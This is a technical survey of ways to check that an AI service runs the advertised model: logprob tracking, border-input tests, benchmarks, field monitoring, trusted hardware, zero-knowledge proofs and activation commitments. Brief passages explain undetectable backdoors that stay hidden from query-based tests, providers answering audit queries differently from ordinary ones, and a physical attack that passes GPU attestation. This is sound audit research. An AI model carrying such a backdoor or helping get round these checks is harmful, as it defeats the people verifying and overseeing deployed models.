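This objective avoids exact ties. With two tokens at temperature 1, the entropy changes with the logit gap g at a rate of −g × p(1 − p), where p is the leading token's probability. The rate is zero at a tie, where the entropy is at its maximum, and largest when p is about 82%. The penalty on H pushes the search towards even more certain answers. RESF and B3IT therefore favour quite different prompts. Ties are most useful when the verifier can set the temperature close to zero, while RESF has to work at whatever temperature the provider uses.

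Hu and colleagues claim that the chance of an answer other than the most likely one is at most the entropy, H, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. This is not true in general. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, H is 0.325, and with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens the claimed limit is 2.8%, but the true chance is 10%. The chance is never greater than H itself, so low entropy still reduces false alarms, but by less than they claim.

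RESF sends each prompt repeatedly and applies two rules. The first raises an alarm if a token from outside the recorded list appears too early in the sequence of answers. The second checks whether a different temperature could explain the observed frequencies. Changing the temperature raises every probability to the same power β and rescales the results to add up to 1:

q_i = p_i^β / (p_1^β + … + p_K^β)

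Suppose the recorded probabilities of three tokens are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Halving the temperature (β = 2) changes them to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, so the verifier would accept frequencies close to these. Frequencies of 66.5%, 9.0% and 24.5% would raise an alarm after enough draws, because no change of temperature can reverse the order of two tokens. The rule is much less useful if only two tokens ever appear, because a different temperature could then explain any increase in the leading token's share, and the verifier could not attribute it to tampering.

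Hu and colleagues report a best accuracy of 98.8% in detecting, with five prompts, very light fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. The 99.2% for ESF is a minimum over the alterations tested, so comparing the two figures does not show which method is better. Both figures also depend on the provider treating the test prompts like any others. Hoque and colleagues found that a fingerprint's sensitivity can help a dishonest provider recognise it.

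## How small a change can each method detect in a language model, and what has monitoring found?

In laboratory tests, methods that use log probabilities can detect a single step of fine-tuning in a language model. Methods that use border inputs are nearly as sensitive and need only the returned tokens, while tests that compare longer sampled answers usually detect only much larger changes. Researchers have run the cheaper methods on commercial services and found dozens of suspected changes, but providers have confirmed very few.

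### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange in 2025 to measure how small an alteration a test can detect. It takes a model and produces 58 altered copies, in four series that double in strength at each step:

- Ordinary fine-tuning, which can adjust every weight, runs for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step (10 copies).
- LoRA fine-tuning runs for the same numbers of steps (10 copies).
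- Pruning removes between one weight in 1,024 and all of them, choosing either the smallest weights or random ones (22 copies).
- Noise adds a random number to every weight, with a standard deviation between 1/32,768 and 1 (16 copies).

The training conversations are real exchanges between users and GPT-4. Chauvin and colleagues chose them because they resemble what the models already write, which makes the fine-tuning hard to detect. They applied the benchmark to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and produced 290 altered copies.

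Chauvin and colleagues then compared three methods. Logprob tracking used the one-letter prompt "x", and model equality testing kept its original settings of 25 prompts and 50-token answers at temperature 1. The third method asked 100 multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra from the MMLU test, at temperature 0.1, and compared how often the model got each one right. Each test used ten answers per prompt from the original model and ten from the version under test. They ran 1,000 tests on every altered copy and 1,000 on every unaltered model.

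| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Input and output tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap for most of their length, so the overall scores do not show that logprob tracking is more accurate, or that the two methods are equally accurate. The intervals are wide partly because only five models were tested. Since both methods were tested on the same five, comparing their scores model by model would be more informative than comparing the intervals. Model equality testing scored clearly lower than both.

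An average over the whole benchmark also hides much of the difference between methods, because TinyChange includes alterations that any test should catch, such as removing all of a model's weights, which leaves it unable to produce sensible answers. The methods differ most on the small alterations.

The methods differ much more in cost than in accuracy. The annual figures use OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1 and assume one answer to each prompt per hour. At that pace, a verifier needs ten hours to collect the ten new answers for a complete test. Running a complete logprob test from scratch every hour, with 20 requests, would cost about $2.84 a year, still a small fraction of what the other methods cost.

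Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a monitoring project that ran a set of standard benchmarks on five language models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Border inputs on the same benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) tested B3IT, which tracks prompts with nearly tied top tokens, on an extended version of TinyChange. The extended version covered nine models with up to 9 billion parameters and included much weaker alterations, such as pruning about one weight in a million.

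B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method at that price was model equality testing at temperature zero, with an AUC of 0.61. Model equality testing cost $67 a year to reach 0.88, about 30 times as much as B3IT.

This result also suggests that the low score for model equality testing in the earlier comparison, 0.670 at $146 a year, was partly due to its settings. Random sampling at temperature 1 adds a lot of noise, which a verifier who can choose the temperature can avoid. The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark, though, so the difference between them is not a precise measure of the effect of temperature.

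B3IT is on par with the best methods that use log probabilities according to the paper's abstract, but only "approaches" logprob tracking according to its results section. The published costs, $2.20 for B3IT and $0.14 for logprob tracking, exaggerate the price difference because they cover different numbers of requests. B3IT's figure covers 15 requests an hour, enough for a full set of new answers, while logprob tracking's covers only one. Sending the ten requests an hour that logprob tracking needs for a full set would cost about $1.40. B3IT therefore costs about one and a half times as much per test, and it is slightly less accurate. It also needs an initial search for border inputs, but this adds less than one cent per endpoint on the cheaper commercial services.

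### The smallest detectable changes

Chauvin and colleagues treat an AUC of 0.9 as good detection. In the 2025 comparison, this is the smallest share of weights that each method could detect the removal of:

| Method | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 1 in 1,024, or fewer |
| Multiple-choice questions | 1 in 16 |
| Model equality testing | 1 in 2 |

In a model with 8 billion weights, pruning one in 1,024 affects about 8 million of them. Logprob tracking detected this change, which was the weakest pruning in the 2025 benchmark, so its real limit may be lower. It was at least 512 times as sensitive to pruning as model equality testing, and at least 64 times as sensitive as the multiple-choice test.

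Both of the cheaper methods could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation at a very low learning rate. B3IT's AUC for this alteration was 0.87, just below the threshold for good detection. A user would be unlikely to notice any difference in the model's answers after such a step, so a verifier who gets an alarm can't assume that the change matters.

### Why LoRA is harder to detect

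Every method in the 2025 comparison had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, the only type of alteration on which logprob tracking had no clear lead. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to how far the weights move. They measured the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) between the original and fine-tuned weights of the smallest Qwen model.

| Training steps | LoRA | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ratio |
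|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | About 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | About 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

After 256 steps, LoRA had moved the weights about as far as ordinary fine-tuning did in one step. If smaller weight changes are harder to detect, most of the LoRA copies in TinyChange are harder to detect than even the least-changed copy made by ordinary fine-tuning.

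Chauvin and colleagues argue that LoRA moves the weights less because it can change them in only a few independent directions, eight per weight matrix in their experiments. They treat a LoRA update as an approximation to the full update. The best approximation of rank k keeps only the k largest of the full update's singular values σ_i, which measure its strength in each direction, so its length is

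√(σ_1² + … + σ_k²)

This is never greater than the length of the full update, which includes all the singular values.

The argument explains only a small part of the measured difference. In a square matrix with 1,000 rows, the eight largest singular values always account for at least √(8/1,000), or 9%, of the full length. Restricting the update to eight directions could therefore shorten it by a factor of at most 11, not the measured 3,000. The experiments also applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. Another likely cause is how LoRA starts. It adds the product of two small matrices to the original weights, and one of them normally starts at zero, so the product hardly changes in the first few steps. The ratio in the table falls as training continues, which fits this explanation.

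Some LoRA fine-tuning is easier to detect than this. TinyChange uses the same very low learning rate for both kinds of training, but people who train with LoRA usually choose a much higher one. Using LoRA to change a model's behaviour noticeably requires changing its outputs, and therefore its log probabilities, much more than in these copies.

### Detecting quantisation

TinyChange contains no quantised models, although some of its noise is similar in size to the rounding errors from quantisation. For example, if the largest weight in a group is 0.1, an 8-bit format rounds the others in steps of about 0.0008, which gives errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0002. The weakest noise in TinyChange is several times smaller.

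Cai and colleagues found that classifiers could not tell the text of 8-bit quantised models from that of the originals, although the same kind of classifier could distinguish larger and smaller models of one family about 80% of the time. They also asked the models directly. Many could name their family and developer, but their answers about size or quantisation were correct less than 5% of the time. The provider can also make the answers useless with a system prompt that gives the model a false identity.

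A local copy of the model does not always make a change detectable. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three tests, including model equality testing and the rank-based test, on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. None of the tests could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. The rank-based test did best in three of the other four cases (the 8-bit Llama and all three 4-bit models).

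The choice of prompt can matter as much as the choice of test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) looked for signs that a provider had replaced a 16-bit, 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 4-bit version. With a prompt that allowed many different answers, the test flagged 42% of the 4-bit model's answers. With a more predictable prompt, it flagged only 6%, barely above the false-positive rate of about 5%.

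The paper also calculates how many queries a verifier needs if the provider uses the 4-bit version for only a share ε of requests:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here q is the chance that an answer from the 4-bit version shows that it came from that version, and δ is the accepted chance of seeing no such answer. With ε = 10%, q = 42% and δ = 5%, this gives about 72 queries.

Seventy-two queries are too few for a firm conclusion if 5% of honest answers also look suspicious. An honest provider would then produce 3.6 suspicious answers on average, and the dishonest one about 6.3. These averages are so close that random variation would often make the two providers hard to tell apart. The verifier would need about 380 queries to catch the dishonest provider 90% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

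*API-TAIL* detects partial substitution by looking for a few unusual answers rather than a shift in the average. If an honest provider uses an unusual temperature or system prompt, all its answers become somewhat more or less typical of the claimed model. A provider that sometimes uses a substitute returns mostly normal answers and a few that remain unusual under any reasonable settings. The method reportedly detects low rates of substitution with few queries and does better than adapted versions of the rank-based test and model equality testing.

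A more encouraging result for 8-bit models comes from Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 requests from a fixed set of prompts and receives a few tokens for each. It converts every answer into a list of numbers, x for an earlier answer and y for a later one, and calculates the energy distance for each prompt:

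2E|x − y| − E|x − x′| − E|y − y′|

This works like the discrepancy in model equality testing, but with distances in place of similarities. It is zero if the answers come from the same distribution and positive otherwise. The system adds up the distances across all prompts and applies a permutation test to the total.

When Leshin and colleagues replaced a 16-bit Qwen model with 14 billion parameters with an 8-bit version, the next hourly check detected the change. The checks also immediately detected switches to a different model family, a newer model version and different inference software. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect, because each check gave only weak evidence and the system had to accumulate it. Every check uses the same baseline sample, so an unusual baseline would affect all the later comparisons.

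Cai and colleagues' weak results for model equality testing don't necessarily contradict those of Leshin and colleagues. Cai and colleagues used 25 prompts with long answers, a different measure of similarity and other models, while Leshin and colleagues describe individual trials, which don't give a detection rate. The evidence suggests that a verifier can detect 8-bit quantisation from text with enough well-chosen queries, but a particular test may not detect it in a particular model.

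### Four months of logprob tracking

From mid-2025, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per year of tracking | Total tracking time (years) | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 71 |
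| Fireworks AI | 9 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Nebius AI | 7 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 14 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 42.8 | 189 |

No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes, so there is no direct way to tell how many were real or what caused them. The strict threshold makes random false alarms unlikely, but many more smaller changes could have gone undetected.

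Some of the suspected changes may have been trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both a free and a paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate changes is closer to 35.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because the published weights do not change. If all the endpoints from OpenAI, Azure and xAI served closed models, open-weight models made up 74% of the tracking time, but they also changed more often, about 1.1 times a year compared with 0.3 for closed models. This difference could reflect the providers more than the models, since the companies that host open-weight models are mostly different from those that develop closed ones.

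OpenAI's record of no detected changes is probably not due to chance. At the average rate of 0.86 a year, one would expect about six changes in 6.9 years of tracking. But the tracking could detect only changes that were large enough to pass the threshold and visible in the first token after the letter "x". Hyperbolic and DeepSeek were tracked too briefly to support a conclusion.

### Monitoring from text alone

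For the 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints for border inputs. Their live monitoring came earlier and drew on a different list of 93 endpoints, 53 of which had at least one border input. They queried these 53 once a day for 23 days, collecting three new answers per border input.

They counted a change if the average difference from the baseline, measured as total variation, stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for an equal period. They expect a value of 0.5 when two equally likely answers become one. Eight endpoints met this condition, which corresponds to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate from logprob tracking, but the two studies covered different services in different months and used different rules.

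A public record supports one of the eight. According to Together AI's changelog, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters, on 29 January 2026. Chauvin calls the redirect silent, "though with a public announcement". A developer who did not read the changelog could have kept using the old name without knowing that requests were going to another model.

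Two more of the eight changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two providers may have made a similar swap, though they have no confirmation from either provider.

A clearer confirmation came in December 2025, after Stability Monitor flagged a change in the endpoint of Parasail, a company that hosts models. Parasail told Leshin and colleagues that a machine had failed and that the company had moved to another hardware supplier. Stability Monitor had correctly detected a change in output, but tampering with the model was not the cause.

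Leshin and colleagues also compared providers of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. Such frequent alarms are more likely to come from a service that constantly varies, perhaps because it spreads requests over different machines, than from a series of new models. The providers' outputs differed enough to identify which provider had produced a given set of answers. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) mentions the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a test that checks how other companies run Kimi models.

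### Faults that companies disclosed

Companies themselves have reported some of the best-documented changes. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. The company wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025).

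*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists faults including routing errors and output corrupted with unexpected characters. At their peak, the routing errors affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The faults went undetected for weeks.

Outside monitoring might also have missed a fault like this. Anthropic does not return log probabilities, so a verifier would have had to rely on text. Suppose a border input normally gives two answers equally often, and the 16% of requests that are misrouted always give the first. The first answer's share would rise only from 50% to 58%. Assuming random draws, separating these shares by two standard errors takes about 310 answers from before the fault and 310 from during it. Three answers a day to each of five prompts would be far too few, unless the misrouted requests produced an answer that had never appeared before.

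In the other well-known case from 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions. According to Chauvin and colleagues' summary of posts by xAI and its co-founder Igor Babuschkin, the company blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Logprob tracking is meant to detect changes to a system prompt, but only on the service it queries. A verifier monitoring xAI's developer interface could have found nothing wrong while X users were getting answers shaped by the altered prompt.

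## What does a passed test prove?

A passed test shows that the deployed model gave the expected answers to the queries the verifier sent. This is good evidence against any alteration that would probably have changed at least one of those answers, but almost no evidence against other alterations. It can't prove that the weights are identical, because many different models would give the same answers.

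A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 128 billion bits. A thousand one-token answers from a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens carry at most about 17,000 bits. On average, each possible set of answers could therefore come from any of 2 to the power of nearly 128 billion weight files. Most of these files would be useless as language models, but some are lightly altered versions of the original.

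How much a pass should reassure the owner depends on the suspected alteration. If the owner's initial estimate of the probability of tampering is π, the test's missing rate is m, and an unaltered model always passes, the probability of tampering after a pass is

πm / (πm + 1 − π)

Suppose π, the probability of tampering before the test, is 10% and the test uses ten inputs. If the suspected alteration flips the labels of half of such inputs, a pass lowers the probability of tampering to about 0.01%. If it flips the labels of 1% of them, a pass lowers the probability only to 9.1%.

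If 300 ordinary customer photographs drawn at random all keep their labels, the owner can be 95% confident that the label has changed for at most about 1% of all customers' photographs. Fragile inputs can reveal much smaller changes, but they don't give this kind of bound because their flip rate relative to ordinary photographs depends on the alteration.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves a related limit for regulators auditing a platform that can manipulate its model to pass. If the type of model can reproduce any labelling of the data, no way of choosing the queries beats random sampling. This is a worst-case result, and in practice fragile inputs do better than random sampling against alterations such as compression that aren't meant to evade the test.

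### Backdoors that leave other answers alone

The verifier doesn't know a backdoor's trigger, so a test reveals the backdoor only if installing it also changed the model's answers to other inputs. Retraining a model usually changes those answers too, which is why the tests on image classifiers detected trojans.

A more careful attacker could evade these tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones using only queries. The paper constructs backdoors that meet this definition.

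The definition does not mention an owner who has kept the original model, but a copy might not help much. If the trigger works like a password of 20 random digits, and the backdoor has no effect without it, each test input would have only a one in 10²⁰ chance of revealing the backdoor.

### When the first measurement is the reference

Cai and colleagues note that a user of a closed model has no reference model to check log probabilities against. The user has only a first measurement of the service, which may already come from an altered model.

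Suppose a provider switches to a smaller model on 1 March, a user records a baseline on 10 March, and the provider restores the original on 1 April. The user's test passes while the smaller model is in use and raises an alarm when the original returns. The same problem arises whenever the provider announces an update, because the user has to record a new baseline and can't tell whether anything else changed at the same time.

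Another user's older baseline for the same endpoint would extend the comparison back in time, but would not show that the earliest version was the one advertised. The developer could publish reference answers, but a dishonest provider would then know the test prompts. Giving the answers privately to an auditor avoids this. If the developer also runs the service, however, the company being tested supplies the reference answers.

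### An altered model for some of the requests

A provider can send some requests to an altered model and the rest to the original. Let q be the share that goes to the altered model, and s the probability that a test input exposes that model when it answers. A single request then reveals the alteration with probability qs, and n independent requests reveal it with probability

1 − (1 − qs)^n

If the altered model answers 10% of requests (q) and each of those answers has a 50% chance of revealing the alteration (s), the verifier needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of detection. Five would be enough if the altered model answered every request. The table gives the number for other cases.

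| Share of requests altered (q) | s = 100% | s = 50% | s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 | 29 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

Log probabilities can raise s to almost 100% if the alteration shifts them by much more than the usual noise. For q = 10%, this reduces the number of requests needed from 59 to 29. No form of output can reduce it further, because at least one request has to reach the altered model. The formula also assumes that one changed answer is conclusive, so tests on randomly sampled text usually need more requests.

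The requests are not independent if the provider chooses the model by account or region. Suppose 10% of accounts get the altered model. A verifier with one randomly assigned account detects it with probability

q[1 − (1 − s)^n]

which never exceeds 10%, however many requests the verifier sends. One request from each of 59 randomly chosen accounts would bring the probability back to 95%, but accounts opened for testing may not be typical of the provider's customers. If the altered model serves only one region, the verifier has to send requests from that region.

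A user who cares only about their own service can test from their own account, but an owner or auditor who wants to know what all customers receive needs a much wider sample.

### Test queries and ordinary queries

All these probabilities assume that the provider answers test queries in the same way as any others. A provider can misreport by answering an auditor with one model and its customers with another. This undercuts the claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. The paper contrasts these results with audits of human hiring decisions, where the people involved can misreport their preferences.

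Even a test that uses log probabilities assumes that the provider treats test queries like ordinary ones. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could return correct log probabilities only for the queries it takes to be audits. Hoque and colleagues find that making test inputs more sensitive also makes them easier to distinguish from ordinary ones, which can cancel their advantage.

An owner with the reference model can rely less on this assumption by checking answers that customers have already received, with their permission, because the provider handled those requests as ordinary traffic. Ordinary inputs are less sensitive to alterations, so the owner would need more of them. The provider's own logs can't replace this check. As noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* observes, a log shows that a request took place but not which weights produced the answer.

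### Trusted hardware

A provider that cooperates can supply stronger evidence, for example by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that the operator's other software cannot read or alter. When the system starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier checks this signed statement, called an attestation, before sending any requests.

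An attestation is better evidence than an ordinary file hash because the hardware that runs the software also takes the measurement. The verifier still has to know which measurement to expect. According to Cai and colleagues, this requires open-source serving software and a way to distribute or verify hashes of the model's weights. If the expected hash came from an altered model, that model would produce a valid attestation.

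The slowdown is fairly small for a busy service. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on an Nvidia H100 GPU, protection reduced throughput by 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and Copik measured reductions of 4% to 8% on the same type of GPU, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200.

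In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report that the slowdown from confidential computing on Nvidia's B200 depends mainly on the software. They measured a performance loss of 1% to 3% in a well-configured system and 30% to 40% with standard software. Every command to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In their simulation of one step of text generation, the step took 2.41 times as long with protection when the software sent 181 separate commands, but only 1.04 times as long when it combined them. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection is secure.

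The verifier has to trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could pass Nvidia's attestation while running an unprotected workload. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel.

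The verifier suspects the provider, and a provider that owns its servers has both kinds of access. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protection. If the provider rents its machines from a cloud company, the verifier can rely on that company's physical security, as long as the verifier can confirm where the machines are.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a provider carried out a specified calculation, without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties the provider to specific weights without disclosing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this input. The verifier checks the proof without running the model.

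Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, in which the verifier tests a claimed total by asking a series of random questions. A provider that claimed a false total would almost certainly answer at least one incorrectly. Each question halves the number of terms still to be checked, so a sum of about a million terms needs only 20 questions.

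The provider has to account for every intermediate number in exact arithmetic, which is much slower than the approximate arithmetic AI chips are built for. Using a system called zkLLM, Xia and colleagues took 47.8 seconds to prove the calculation of one layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for 2,048 tokens, 249 times as long as the ordinary calculation. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a faster run of the same system, in which proving the whole model's calculation took 388 seconds and verifying it took 2.4 seconds.

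Karvonen and colleagues call such proofs impractical for production. They cite an estimate that, for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, the commitments would take 23 days and the proofs 18 days. This is probably far too high because it multiplies the time for one commitment and one proof by 2,000. Xia and colleagues explain that a provider can reuse its commitment to the weights and that newer systems prove a whole answer at once. One of these, DeepProve, handles 86 tokens a minute, but for a model with only 270 million parameters.

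The company Attestable claims 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. Xia and colleagues note that this figure comes from a vendor's blog post that was not peer-reviewed. According to noze, Attestable labels the benchmark alpha and ran it on a single sequence of 16,000 tokens.

A proof removes the need to trust the provider or the chip maker, but someone still has to vouch for the commitment. In *NanoZK* (2026), the verifier compares the commitment with the model's announced identity. An owner can calculate that identity from the original weights, but a user of a closed model has to take the developer's word for it. Even a correct proof for a model of the advertised size doesn't show that the model is as capable as its size suggests. Xia and colleagues cite work showing that a provider can choose weights that make a large model compute the same thing as a much smaller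 one.

The software that produces and checks the proofs also has to be correct. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified for part of their tests, the code did not tie the values of the weights to the claim it proved, so changing only the weights still produced a valid proof. The systems they measured first convert the model to integers or similar fixed-precision numbers, so a proof applies to the converted model, whose answers may differ slightly from the original's.

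Schemes that need less computation reveal and check selected parts of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol that takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the whole calculation and 12 milliseconds to verify a proof. The verifier needs only a commitment to the weights, but each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and includes some of the weights, which the developer of a closed model might not want to disclose.

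### Activation commitments

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compact record of the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers its layers produce. A verifier with the same weights can check this record by running the model on the finished text.

1. For every 32 tokens, the provider selects the 128 largest activations from the last layer before the logits. Rounding affects large values less than small ones.
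2. The provider encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the activations.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and finds the 128 largest activations there.
4. The verifier compares the two sets and accepts the answer if the differences are small enough. One condition is that at most 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size.

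Running the same model on different GPUs or with different attention software produced at most 28 exponent mismatches. Short changes to the system prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The test classified every case correctly.

For a 13-billion-parameter model, creating the record takes the provider 0.26 milliseconds per token, and validation takes 81 milliseconds. The verifier can process all the tokens at once because the answer already exists, while the provider had to generate them one by one. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation.

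INTELLECT-2 also checks answers at random after the provider has committed to them, and penalises invalid ones. The provider doesn't know in advance which answers the project will check, so it cannot use the correct model only for those. If 10% of answers came from an altered model and a check always detected such an answer, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The verifier needs the weights but doesn't have to trust the provider's hardware, so a user of a closed model would have to trust the owner or an auditor to run the checks. A valid record doesn't prove that the advertised model wrote the text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a provider that generates the answer with a cheaper model and uses the advertised one only to calculate the activations.

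The TOPLOC paper predicts that slight fine-tuning will be hard to detect, and it reports only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference. Logprob tracking detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, even though it measures much less of the calculation. TOPLOC has to tolerate differences between the provider's machines and the verifier's, whereas logprob tracking compares a service with its own earlier answers.
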